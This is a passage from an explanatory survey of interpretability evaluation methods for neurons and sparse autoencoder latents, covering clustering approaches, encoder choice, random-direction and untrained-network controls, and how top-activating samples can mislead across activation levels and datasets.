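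Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that activated a channel most strongly in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. Pasting a matching patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.

This suggests that the clusters reflect a difference that affects the channel's activation. It is less clear that the channel responds to both clusters, because a patch from the other cluster was also among its 50 strongest and should have kept the activation high. Possibly the patch no longer fitted its surroundings. A comparison with low-scoring channels would have helped show whether the effect is related to polysemanticity.

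### Clustering by what causes the activation

DUNE, the method by Bağcı and colleagues, compares images by why they activate a neuron rather than by how they look. It does this by tracing each activation back to the previous layer. A neuron with weights $W$ computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations $q$, so upstream unit $j$ contributes $W_j q_j$. DUNE calculates these contributions for each of the neuron's top activations, scales each vector of contributions to unit length, and groups similar vectors with a clustering algorithm that infers the number of groups from the data.

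It then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. If an upstream unit contributes much more to one group than to the others, its weight goes to that group's subunit. Several groups can share a weight, and if no groups clearly stand out, all the subunits get equal parts. The subunits' weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits' values add up to the neuron's original value and the network's output doesn't change. An SAE, by contrast, only approximates the activations it replaces.

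Bağcı and colleagues scored the results with a modified MonoSemanticity score. Their version includes only the 100 top-activating images, which avoids the problem with raw neurons, and compares the tested model's own vectors at the position where each activation peaks. On the vision model DINOv2, the average score rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for DUNE's subunits, where 100 means identical vectors. A second measure, the correlation between a unit's actual activations and those predicted from a one-concept description, rose from 0.10 to 0.34.

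In the comparisons by vision-language models, DUNE won 67% of the time, second to Semi-NMF, whose similarity score was only 51.2. The two measures still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 12 sets of units.

DUNE assumes that different concepts reach a neuron through different upstream units. If an upstream unit responds to both cats and cars, DUNE can't separate them at that point. It could also split a single concept in two if, for example, one set of upstream units detects dogs from the front and another detects them from the side.

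Such methods are easier to test when the right answer is known. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a combined dataset of bird species and car models, in which some features served both birds and cars. For each feature, they recorded which of the network's ReLUs were on or off for the images that activated it, and clustered these patterns. The clusters separated birds from cars perfectly for every mixed feature. This result is encouraging, but birds and cars are very different concepts, and one step of the method, linear discriminant analysis, uses class labels.

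### How much depends on the encoder

The encoder greatly affects the size of a score but may have less effect on rankings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the raw neurons' average score was 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP, while the SAE's average was 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with CLIP. Yet with either encoder, the scores matched the human judgments on about 81% of the 1,000 pairs. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable unless one subtracts the average similarity of random images. As a share of the distance from that baseline to 1, the SAE's latents scored about 18% with DINOv2 and 25% with CLIP.

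Subtracting a baseline doesn't help if the encoder and the tested model fail to distinguish the same things. If CLIP gives huskies and wolves similar vectors, a dimension of CLIP that mixes them will probably get a high consistency score when another version of CLIP is the encoder. The risk is greatest when the tested model is also the encoder, as in the evaluation of DUNE. Bağcı and colleagues chose this on purpose, so that the score would cover only distinctions the model makes. This is reasonable for comparing several methods on one model, but it is a poor way to find out whether that model confuses two things that people consider unrelated.

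An encoder may also base similarity on appearance more than meaning. It may give a high score to a brown dog and a brown loaf of bread, and a low one to a photograph of a violin, a line drawing of one and a page of sheet music, which share a theme. Encoders differ in how closely their similarity scores match human judgements. Colin and colleagues found that people could interpret a vision model's features more easily when the model's broad categories of similarity were closer to human ones. The same comparison could help in choosing an encoder.

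Comparing whole images adds to this problem. A latent for bicycle wheels may activate on photographs of streets, shops and living rooms, whose vectors will mostly reflect the scenes. Cropping each image around the activation peak reduces this effect.

Finally, an encoder can't recognise a shared concept that it doesn't represent. The CLIP latent that Lim and colleagues found for the word "MILK" might be active on cartons, shop signs and posters. An encoder that doesn't represent written words would give these images low similarities and make the latent look meaningless. A simple check is whether the encoder rates photographs of the same word on different objects as more similar than random photographs of such objects. If it doesn't, a low score for this latent is uninformative.

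## Comparing with random directions and untrained networks

A consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing what a dimension with no special meaning would score. The top samples for such a dimension often look more alike than a random handful of images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units of image classifiers with random directions, each of which mixes all the units in a layer. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the top held-out images for one unit were all 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were all 5s except for a single 0. In AlexNet, a larger classifier, the top photographs for both units and random directions also seemed to share a meaning.

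Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that this casts doubt on the idea that networks disentangle factors across coordinates. Their comparison was informal, with only a few rows of published images and no scores. Their captions were also flexible enough to fit many sets of digits, because some offered two alternatives. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to the reverse. Even so, the result shows that similarity among top-activating images is not enough to distinguish a unit from a random direction. Researchers have since found convincing patterns along random directions in the language model BERT too.

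### Four controls

The table lists four controls, from the least strict to the strictest:

| Control | How to make it | What it shows if the real dimension scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Replace the top K samples with K random ones | The samples have more in common than the dataset's inputs usually do |
| Shuffled activations | Shuffle the dimension's values among the inputs | The score doesn't just reflect how many inputs are active and how strongly |
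| Random directions | Rank the inputs along random unit vectors in the same activation space | The dimension is more consistent than other directions in the layer |
| Untrained network | Repeat the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights | The consistency depends on what the network learned |

For a plain top-K grid, shuffling the activations has the same effect as drawing random samples. Shuffling matters for scores that use every activation, such as activation-weighted similarity, and for rare dimensions, which can score well by luck. With text, shuffling whole documents is better than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic.

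When a study selects its best results, the control also has to include that selection. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, took lists of 50 related words, such as animals or emotions, and looked for the dimension of a language model whose sign best separated each list from the rest of the vocabulary. The best dimensions scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, where 0.5 means no separation. Since the best of several thousand dimensions will beat 0.5 by chance, these scores should be compared with the best scores for random lists. For 100 random lists of 50 words, the 95th percentile of the best scores was 0.63 to 0.65. Similarly, a paper that displays the ten most consistent of 2,048 dimensions should compare them with the ten most consistent of 2,048 random directions.

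Drawing an independent normally distributed number for each coordinate and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a random direction. For scores that count active inputs, the threshold along each random direction should make the same share of inputs active as the real dimension does.

### Why random directions collect similar inputs

Trained networks tend to place similar inputs close together, and inputs that are close together have similar values along every direction. For any unit vector $v$ and any two activation vectors $x$ and $y$,

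$$|v \cdot x - v \cdot y| = |v \cdot (x - y)| \le \lVert x - y \rVert$$

If one photograph of a dog has a very high value along a random direction, photographs close to it in activation space will have high values too.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and along a random direction the class averages vary three times as much as the images within a class. If all these values are normally distributed, the highest class average will typically be about 1.6 within-class standard deviations above the next. To reach the top ten, an image from the second class would have to be almost four standard deviations above its own class average, and only about one in 25,000 images is that far above. The direction's top-10 purity would be close to 100%, far above the 27.5% expected for ten random images. If the two leading classes had nearly equal averages, the top ten would include images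 from both and the direction would look polysemantic.

Mixed directions can have consistent top images even in a perfectly disentangled representation. Suppose every dog has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, every cat $(0, 1, 0)$ and every car $(0, 0, 1)$. Along the direction $(0.2, 0.5, 0.84)$, dogs have a value of 0.2, cats 0.5 and cars 0.84, so the top images are all cars, as they are for the third axis. The two directions differ only further down the ranking, where the third axis is 0 for cats and dogs but the mixed direction is not. The 2013 result is therefore weak evidence against disentanglement.

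### Rotation symmetry and what breaks it

For some training objectives, the axes can't be special. Wang and colleagues prove this for any objective that depends only on dot products, as ordinary contrastive losses do. For an encoder $f$, any rotation matrix $R$ and any unit vector $v$:

1. Rotating the features by $R$ leaves every dot product unchanged, because $R^\top R = I$.
2. The objective therefore stays the same, and if $f$ is optimal, so is $Rf$.
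3. If the first row of $R$ is $v$, the first coordinate of $Rf(x)$ is $v \cdot f(x)$.

Every direction in one optimal representation is therefore a coordinate axis in another, equally good one, so the objective does not favour the axes of ordinary contrastive features over other directions. The proof covers only the objective, and the optimiser or the network's architecture could still favour some axes.

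Requiring features to be non-negative can break the rotational symmetry. If one image has the vector $(1, 0)$ and another $(0, 1)$, any rotation makes a coordinate negative, and the only change still allowed is to swap the axes. But if the only vectors were $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, one could rotate them by up to about 37 degrees either way without making a coordinate negative. To guarantee a unique solution, Wang and colleagues therefore assume that each latent class has at least one image that belongs to no other class.

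An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks rotational symmetry. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by training small autoencoders to reproduce images, using activation functions that acted along a chosen set of directions instead of the usual axes. After training, the activation vectors clustered around the chosen directions and not around the usual axes. Untrained networks showed no such clustering. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks. It doesn't show that each direction has a single meaning, which, as Bird notes, would require testing separate categories of images.

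Sparsity penalties have a similar effect, because they depend on the coordinates. The absolute values in $(1, 0)$ add up to 1, while those in $(0.71, 0.71)$, a vector of the same length, add up to 1.42. A penalty on this total therefore favours features that lie along the axes. But sparsity doesn't always single out one set of axes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but some reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that each SAE had learned different axes within it.

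A transformer's residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on its individual coordinates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the residual stream's axes were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected from the symmetry argument. They mainly studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote a description from five strongly activating text fragments, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the activations on ten other fragments. The direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

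SAE latents scored well above both the axes and random directions in early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 the latents were only about as interpretable as directions from independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had little advantage over any of the alternatives. At the time, the comparison was an argument for SAEs. Later studies tested SAE latents against stricter controls.

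### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initial | The model's random starting values | The model's random starting values |
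| Re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Negative control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

The language model Llama 3.1 70B described what activates each of 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to judge whether examples had the right tokens marked. For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random ones overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

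The published samples help explain the high scores. One latent from the re-randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model has top samples that mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Another, from the version with trained embeddings, responds to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. These samples are consistent, but they share a token, not a meaning. The trained model also has latents of this kind, including one for the word "security", but another responds to several words related to economic development.

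Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only a few tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High-entropy latents tended to have poor descriptions in the random models, whereas the trained model had some that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned to compute, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random baselines and measuring how abstract the latents are.

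### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. This tests whether the SAE's own training found the features. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that the SAE adds up to reconstruct an activation vector stay at their random starting values.
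- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The experiments used layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for one SAE type on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a text's language, with 0.5 being chance. The editing score measures how well altering latents changes one fact about a subject while leaving other facts alone.

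| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 randomly chosen latents from up to 15 of its top-activating samples, then use the description to predict which of 100 new samples would activate the latent. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

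The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for top-activating samples, because the encoder determines which samples those are. Its latents are random directions with learned thresholds, and most were clearly less interpretable than a typical trained latent. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the SAE can still learn what each latent responds to. With a soft-frozen decoder, it can also learn a large part of each decoder direction, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction become $0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$, where $d_0$ is its starting value and $u$ is any perpendicular unit vector. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing and editing scores then fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68, but the published results for this stricter minimum don't include interpretability.

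Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs. Across both models and two SAE types, the fully trained SAE still scored significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure, ideally over several random seeds.

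They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents match the true features.

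For images, they compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones on four layers of CLIP. They displayed images from several points in each latent's activation range but didn't score them. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so the difference from the random SAEs wasn't always obvious.

### Real structure in random networks

A high score on an untrained network isn't necessarily a false positive, because the input already has structure and a random network can preserve it. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

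$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active, although their directions change. In a language model, a token has the same embedding each time it appears, so its occurrences can stay close together even after many random layers. The negative control removes this regularity, and its scores drop to near chance. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but did not determine which effect matters more.

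The "Stark" latent therefore does detect a token, but because it comes from a random network, it is not evidence of something the network learned.

Some measures separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores did so for a one-layer transformer, and another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare, so they may not show up as sparse structure in the input.

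Reproducibility is another useful check, because a latent can fit its description well but not reappear when someone retrains the SAE with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing latents that reappeared in nearly every run harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many that reappeared in almost none. Another option is to measure a latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of these effects scored higher for a trained SAE than for a randomly initialised one, especially when the researchers changed the latents more strongly. As the editing scores above show, this kind of test doesn't always work when only part of the SAE is random.

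The right control therefore depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to use a latent to find a certain kind of text needs to show that it works better than chance, even if an untrained network would have worked too. To test the claim that non-negative training gives the axes of a contrastive model their meaning, the natural control is to rotate the model's own features at random and score the new axes in the same way. The score should cover all the active images, because even perfect axes may not beat random directions on their top samples. An untrained encoder would instead test how much of the consistency comes from colours and textures that the images already share.

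## What the top samples leave out: weaker activations and other datasets

Comparisons with random directions and untrained networks give a baseline for how consistent a dimension's top samples are, but they don't show what else activates the dimension. Top samples come from one end of the activation range and from one dataset, so they can miss a second meaning that appears at weaker activations or in other datasets.

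### A dimension that responds to two classes

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 images of class A and 10,000 of class B. Within each class, a dimension's values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 5 for class A and 3 for class B.

The 20 highest values in class A lie above about 7.9. A class B image would need a value almost five standard deviations above its class average to reach that level, and the chance that any of the 10,000 does so is about 0.5%, so the top 20 images are almost certainly all A. Even a grid of the top 100 would have a 93% chance of containing no B. But 9,772 class B images and practically all class A images activate the dimension above 1, so B makes up 49% of the images above that level.

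The classes separate so cleanly at the top because the odds change exponentially with the activation. At a value of $x$, the ratio of A to B is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}} = e^{2(x-4)}$$

The two classes are equally common at 4, and each further step of 1 multiplies the odds of A by 7.4. At 8, the odds are almost 3,000 to 1. Dividing all 20,000 images into five equal groups by activation gives:

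| Group | Values | Share of class A |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | Above 5.28 | 97% |
| Second fifth | 4.41 to 5.28 | 83% |
| Middle fifth | 3.59 to 4.41 | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 2.72 to 3.59 | 17% |
| Weakest fifth | Below 2.72 | 3% |

Even for the same network, the grid also depends on how many images of each class the dataset contains. If there were only 100 images of class A and still 10,000 of class B, the top 20 would have about 12 images of A and 8 of B, and the dimension would look polysemantic. If there were no images of class A, the top 20 would all be B, and the dimension would look like a clean detector of B.

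### Ratings at different activation levels

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how well descriptions of SAE latents fit activations of different strengths. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic language model, and picked four latents with simple themes: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each latent, they took about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the highlighted text matched the theme. A rating of 3 means the latent cleanly identifies the text, 2 means the text or its immediate surroundings are loosely related to the theme, 1 means the connection is vague or further away, and 0 means the theme is irrelevant.

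The strongest activations of all four latents fitted their descriptions very well, but the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The transit latent was weakly active on text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues give several possible explanations for why ratings fall at weaker activations. The strength of an activation might reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how typical an example is. The SAE might have failed to separate two related concepts. Directions that aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with one another. Or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at lower activations. If strength reflects confidence or typicality, the latent can still have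 a single meaning that comes in degrees, but if the SAE failed to separate two concepts, the latent is a mixture of them. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four latents for their straightforward themes, so the results don't show how quickly ratings fall for a typical latent.

A wrong description can't affect the intruder test, because the judge never sees a description. When Paulo and Belrose drew the samples from a latent's weakest decile, the judge's accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than for the strongest decile, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weaker deciles. Weak activations are therefore not just noise, at least for these latents. However, the weak samples could share a different theme from the strong ones.

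Some latents fit a single theme only above a certain activation level. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent from SmolLM2-135M that was active inside docstrings, the explanatory text in Python code, throughout the top seven deciles of its range. Below that, it was active in all sorts of contexts. A viewer who saw only the stronger half of its activations could miss the change.

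### Different concepts at different strengths

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found something close to the two-class example in real language models. They ran labelled texts through models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B and plotted each neuron's values by class. Within each class, the values were roughly normally distributed. The class distributions had different averages and overlapped only partly for the neurons with the highest activations, but largely coincided for those with the lowest.

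They also read some of the texts from AG News, a dataset that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They associated one Llama neuron mainly with business. When its values were near its business average, the articles were about brokerage and company earnings. Near the upper end of that range, they were about technology companies such as Oracle, and near the lower end they were more about international affairs, such as a contract to supply troops in Iraq. Someone who read only the articles at the upper end might have called it a technology neuron. However, the published table gives only three shortened examples for each level, which illustrate the pattern but don't measure it.

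The main experiment tested whether a class's range of activations matters to the model. Haider and colleagues tried to make the model fail on one class by setting a large share of the model's neurons to zero, either for every input or only when a neuron's value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that class. The table shows the drop in classification accuracy in percentage points. DBpedia is a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

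| Model and dataset | Target class, always zero | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama, AG News | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

Setting neurons to zero only within the range did nearly as much damage to the target class and less to the others, so the range carries information about the class. But Llama still lost about half or more of its accuracy on the other classes, so the ranges overlap considerably. A range this wide is unlikely to contain activations from only one class. In the two-class example, the range for class A would run from 2.5 to 7.5 and include 69% of the images of class B. Setting neurons to zero less often could also explain some of the reduction in damage to the other classes. Repeating the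 test with ranges of the same width in other places would show how much.

A related study measures the overlap directly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ of a dimension's values on $k$ classes. If $M$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is the entropy in bits, the separability score is

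$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The separability score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On AG News, the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B scored an average of 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets.

Separability measures how well one could tell the classes apart from a dimension's value. Fereidouni and colleagues treat higher separability as a sign of monosemanticity, but the dimension in the two-class example would score 0.70, about as high as the average latent in the larger SAE, even though it responds to both classes. A dimension also automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from a single class, which probably raises the averages of SAEs with many rare latents.

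The theme can change with activation strength in vision models too. Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures that activated one DINOv3 SAE latent at increasing levels. At low levels, the pictures showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a visible ball. At higher levels, a tennis ball became the main object, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the top images would probably label the latent "tennis balls", though the whole range suggests something closer to tennis. This is a single case, and because the pictures were generated, some of the change could come from the generator rather than the latent. Real photographs from each part of the range would be a good check.

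Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the sharp cutoff of a top-K grid with weights that rise smoothly with activation. An image $x$ with activation $s(x)$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta s(x)}$, so a larger $\beta$ shifts more of the weight to high activations. In the two-class example, the odds of A to B are then $e^{2\beta}$, and class A would make up 73% of the displayed images for $\beta = 0.5$, 88% for $\beta = 1$ and 98% for $\beta = 2$. Both classes stay visible when $\beta$ is small, but a large $\beta$ brings back the original problem by giving nearly all the weight to a few top images.

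### Do weak activations matter to the model?

One could argue that weaker activations can be ignored because they have little effect on what the model does. Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned about low ratings for very weak activations, since the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also report that rounding small activations down to zero can make a latent more specific without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse.

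Other SAE research gives this some support. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared several ways of deciding which latents are active, including setting every value below a threshold to zero and keeping only a fixed number of the largest values. Both reconstructed activations more accurately than the standard ReLU for the same number of active latents, so an SAE doesn't need a long tail of weak activations to work well. But these SAEs were trained without the tail, so the result doesn't show that the tail is unimportant in an SAE that has one.

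Quirke and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained SAEs, and a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input, in which each latent could only be 0 or 1. This removed weak activations, so any uninterpretable information they carried should have disappeared or become easier to see. The average latent did become more interpretable, but the language model's predictions got worse when the new layer replaced its own. Some of the new latents were active on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and had no recognisable theme. In the ordinary version, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they were active, the ordinary version was slightly more interpretable.

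They suspect that the information in the weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, the model does use that information. The experiment is inconclusive because allowing only 0 and 1 also removes the differences between moderate and very strong activations, which could explain some of the worse predictions.

Even if a strong activation has a larger effect than a weak one, weak activations can matter more in total because there are more of them. Suppose a dimension's effect on the output is proportional to its value. Then, in the two-class example, class B would account for 37.5% of the total effect (30,000 out of 80,000), and the top 20 images for 0.2%.

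To find out for a real dimension, one can remove the activations in one part of the range at a time:

1. Divide the inputs that activate the dimension into equal groups by strength.
2. For one group, set the dimension to zero and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Measure how much the model's output changes, for example the error in its next-token predictions.
4. Repeat this for the other groups, and compare both the average change per input and the total for each group.

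If the groups differ in size, each group's total effect matters most for judging what the dimension contributes overall. For an SAE, the effect should be measured on the language model's output, because a small reconstruction error can still affect something the model relies on. If the weakest groups have almost no effect, it is reasonable to describe the dimension by its stronger activations, as long as the description includes the cutoff.

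### One BERT neuron, several meanings

The choice of dataset can mislead as much as the choice of activation level. The best-known evidence comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a marker that BERT places at the start of the sentence, and they call the vector's 768 coordinates neurons.

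The top sentences for neuron 221 from any one of three datasets would have made a convincing grid, but the pattern was different in each. On the Quora questions, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

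To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection the set came from but not whether its sentences were top or random ones. Any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences could count as a pattern, including sentence length.

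| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one did | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither did | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Average number of sentences that fit | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

The top sentences clearly had more in common than random ones, but the neurons did no better than random directions. The patterns also changed from one collection to another, and annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

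That average may come from very few neurons. The paper reports 25 annotated neurons, but its results by collection cover 5, 8, 6 and 6 sets of sentences, which also add up to 25. The 25 therefore appear to be sets of sentences, each from a single collection. If so, at most five neurons could have been annotated on all four collections. The difference between top sentences and random ones is still large enough to be convincing, but the figure of 2.5 is better read as a sign that the problem is common than as a precise estimate.

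BERT's neurons did no better than random directions, which is not very surprising because the axes of this vector, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. The result doesn't show that SAE latents or neurons after a ReLU would also do no better than random directions.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each text collection covers only a narrow part of the language. The sentence vectors formed a separate cluster for each collection on a two-dimensional map, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The most extreme sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region for each collection, much as the two-class dimension has different top images when class A is missing.

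They also compared the activation values of the top ten sentences across pairs of collections, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more weakly than every top sentence from the other. In those cases, an apparent change of meaning between datasets is also a difference in activation strength, and ranking all the sentences together would have pushed one of the two patterns out of the top ten.

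Different regions explain only why the patterns differ. The researchers attribute the existence of patterns to their second cause, local clustering, which also gives random directions consistent top samples in other networks. A cluster of sentences about mathematics can fill the top ten with equations even if mathematics doesn't generally become more common along that direction.

To test this, they compared each top sentence's similarities to the other top sentences with its similarities to its nearest neighbours among all the sentences. If the two distributions match, the top sentences are simply a group of neighbours. The overlap between the distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference was statistically significant overall ($p = 0.0004$), but in only two of the four collections when tested separately. This supports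 the idea that clustering contributes, but the overlap is so small that the test is weak evidence that clustering is the main cause.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top tens of many neurons. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. The patterns persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't fully explain them. Still, anyone publishing many grids should check how often the same inputs appear in them, since two dimensions can seem to have the same theme just because they share an outlier.

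The third cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average, and another found 1.6. For random sentences, the two disagreed 38% of the time about whether there was a pattern, so some of the reported patterns probably depended more on the annotator than on the sentences.

### Directions that held across all four collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning by using the whole activation range instead of the top sentences. For every combination of a neuron and one of 915 common tokens, they divided each collection into fifths by the neuron's activation and counted how often the token appeared in each fifth. For example, "quick" became steadily less common in the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

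If word frequencies were unrelated to activation, the five counts would rise or fall steadily in only 1.7% of cases, since only 2 of the 120 possible orders do so. They actually did so in 23% to 30% of cases, depending on the collection. But only 1.6% of the combinations showed a steady rise in all four collections or a steady fall in all four.

That figure is well above the chance level for four collections. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, multiplying their separate rates would give about 0.06%, and the real figure is around 25 times that. So some directions do track the same words in all four collections. The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly punctuation and common words, such as quotation marks, "can", "is" and "she". These trends would be hard to discover from top sentences, because a reader looking at ten questions about songs is unlikely to notice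 how often they contain "is".

A direction can also combine several consistent concepts. If it combines ten, the top ten sentences might include one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern even though each concept becomes more common further along the direction.

### Later evidence

Later studies have looked at the effect of the dataset without repeating the BERT experiment. Van der Ben and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that the average interpretability of SAE latents is fairly stable across text collections, but the scores of individual latents are not. This is a milder problem than the one in BERT, although a latent's theme could still change while its score stays the same.

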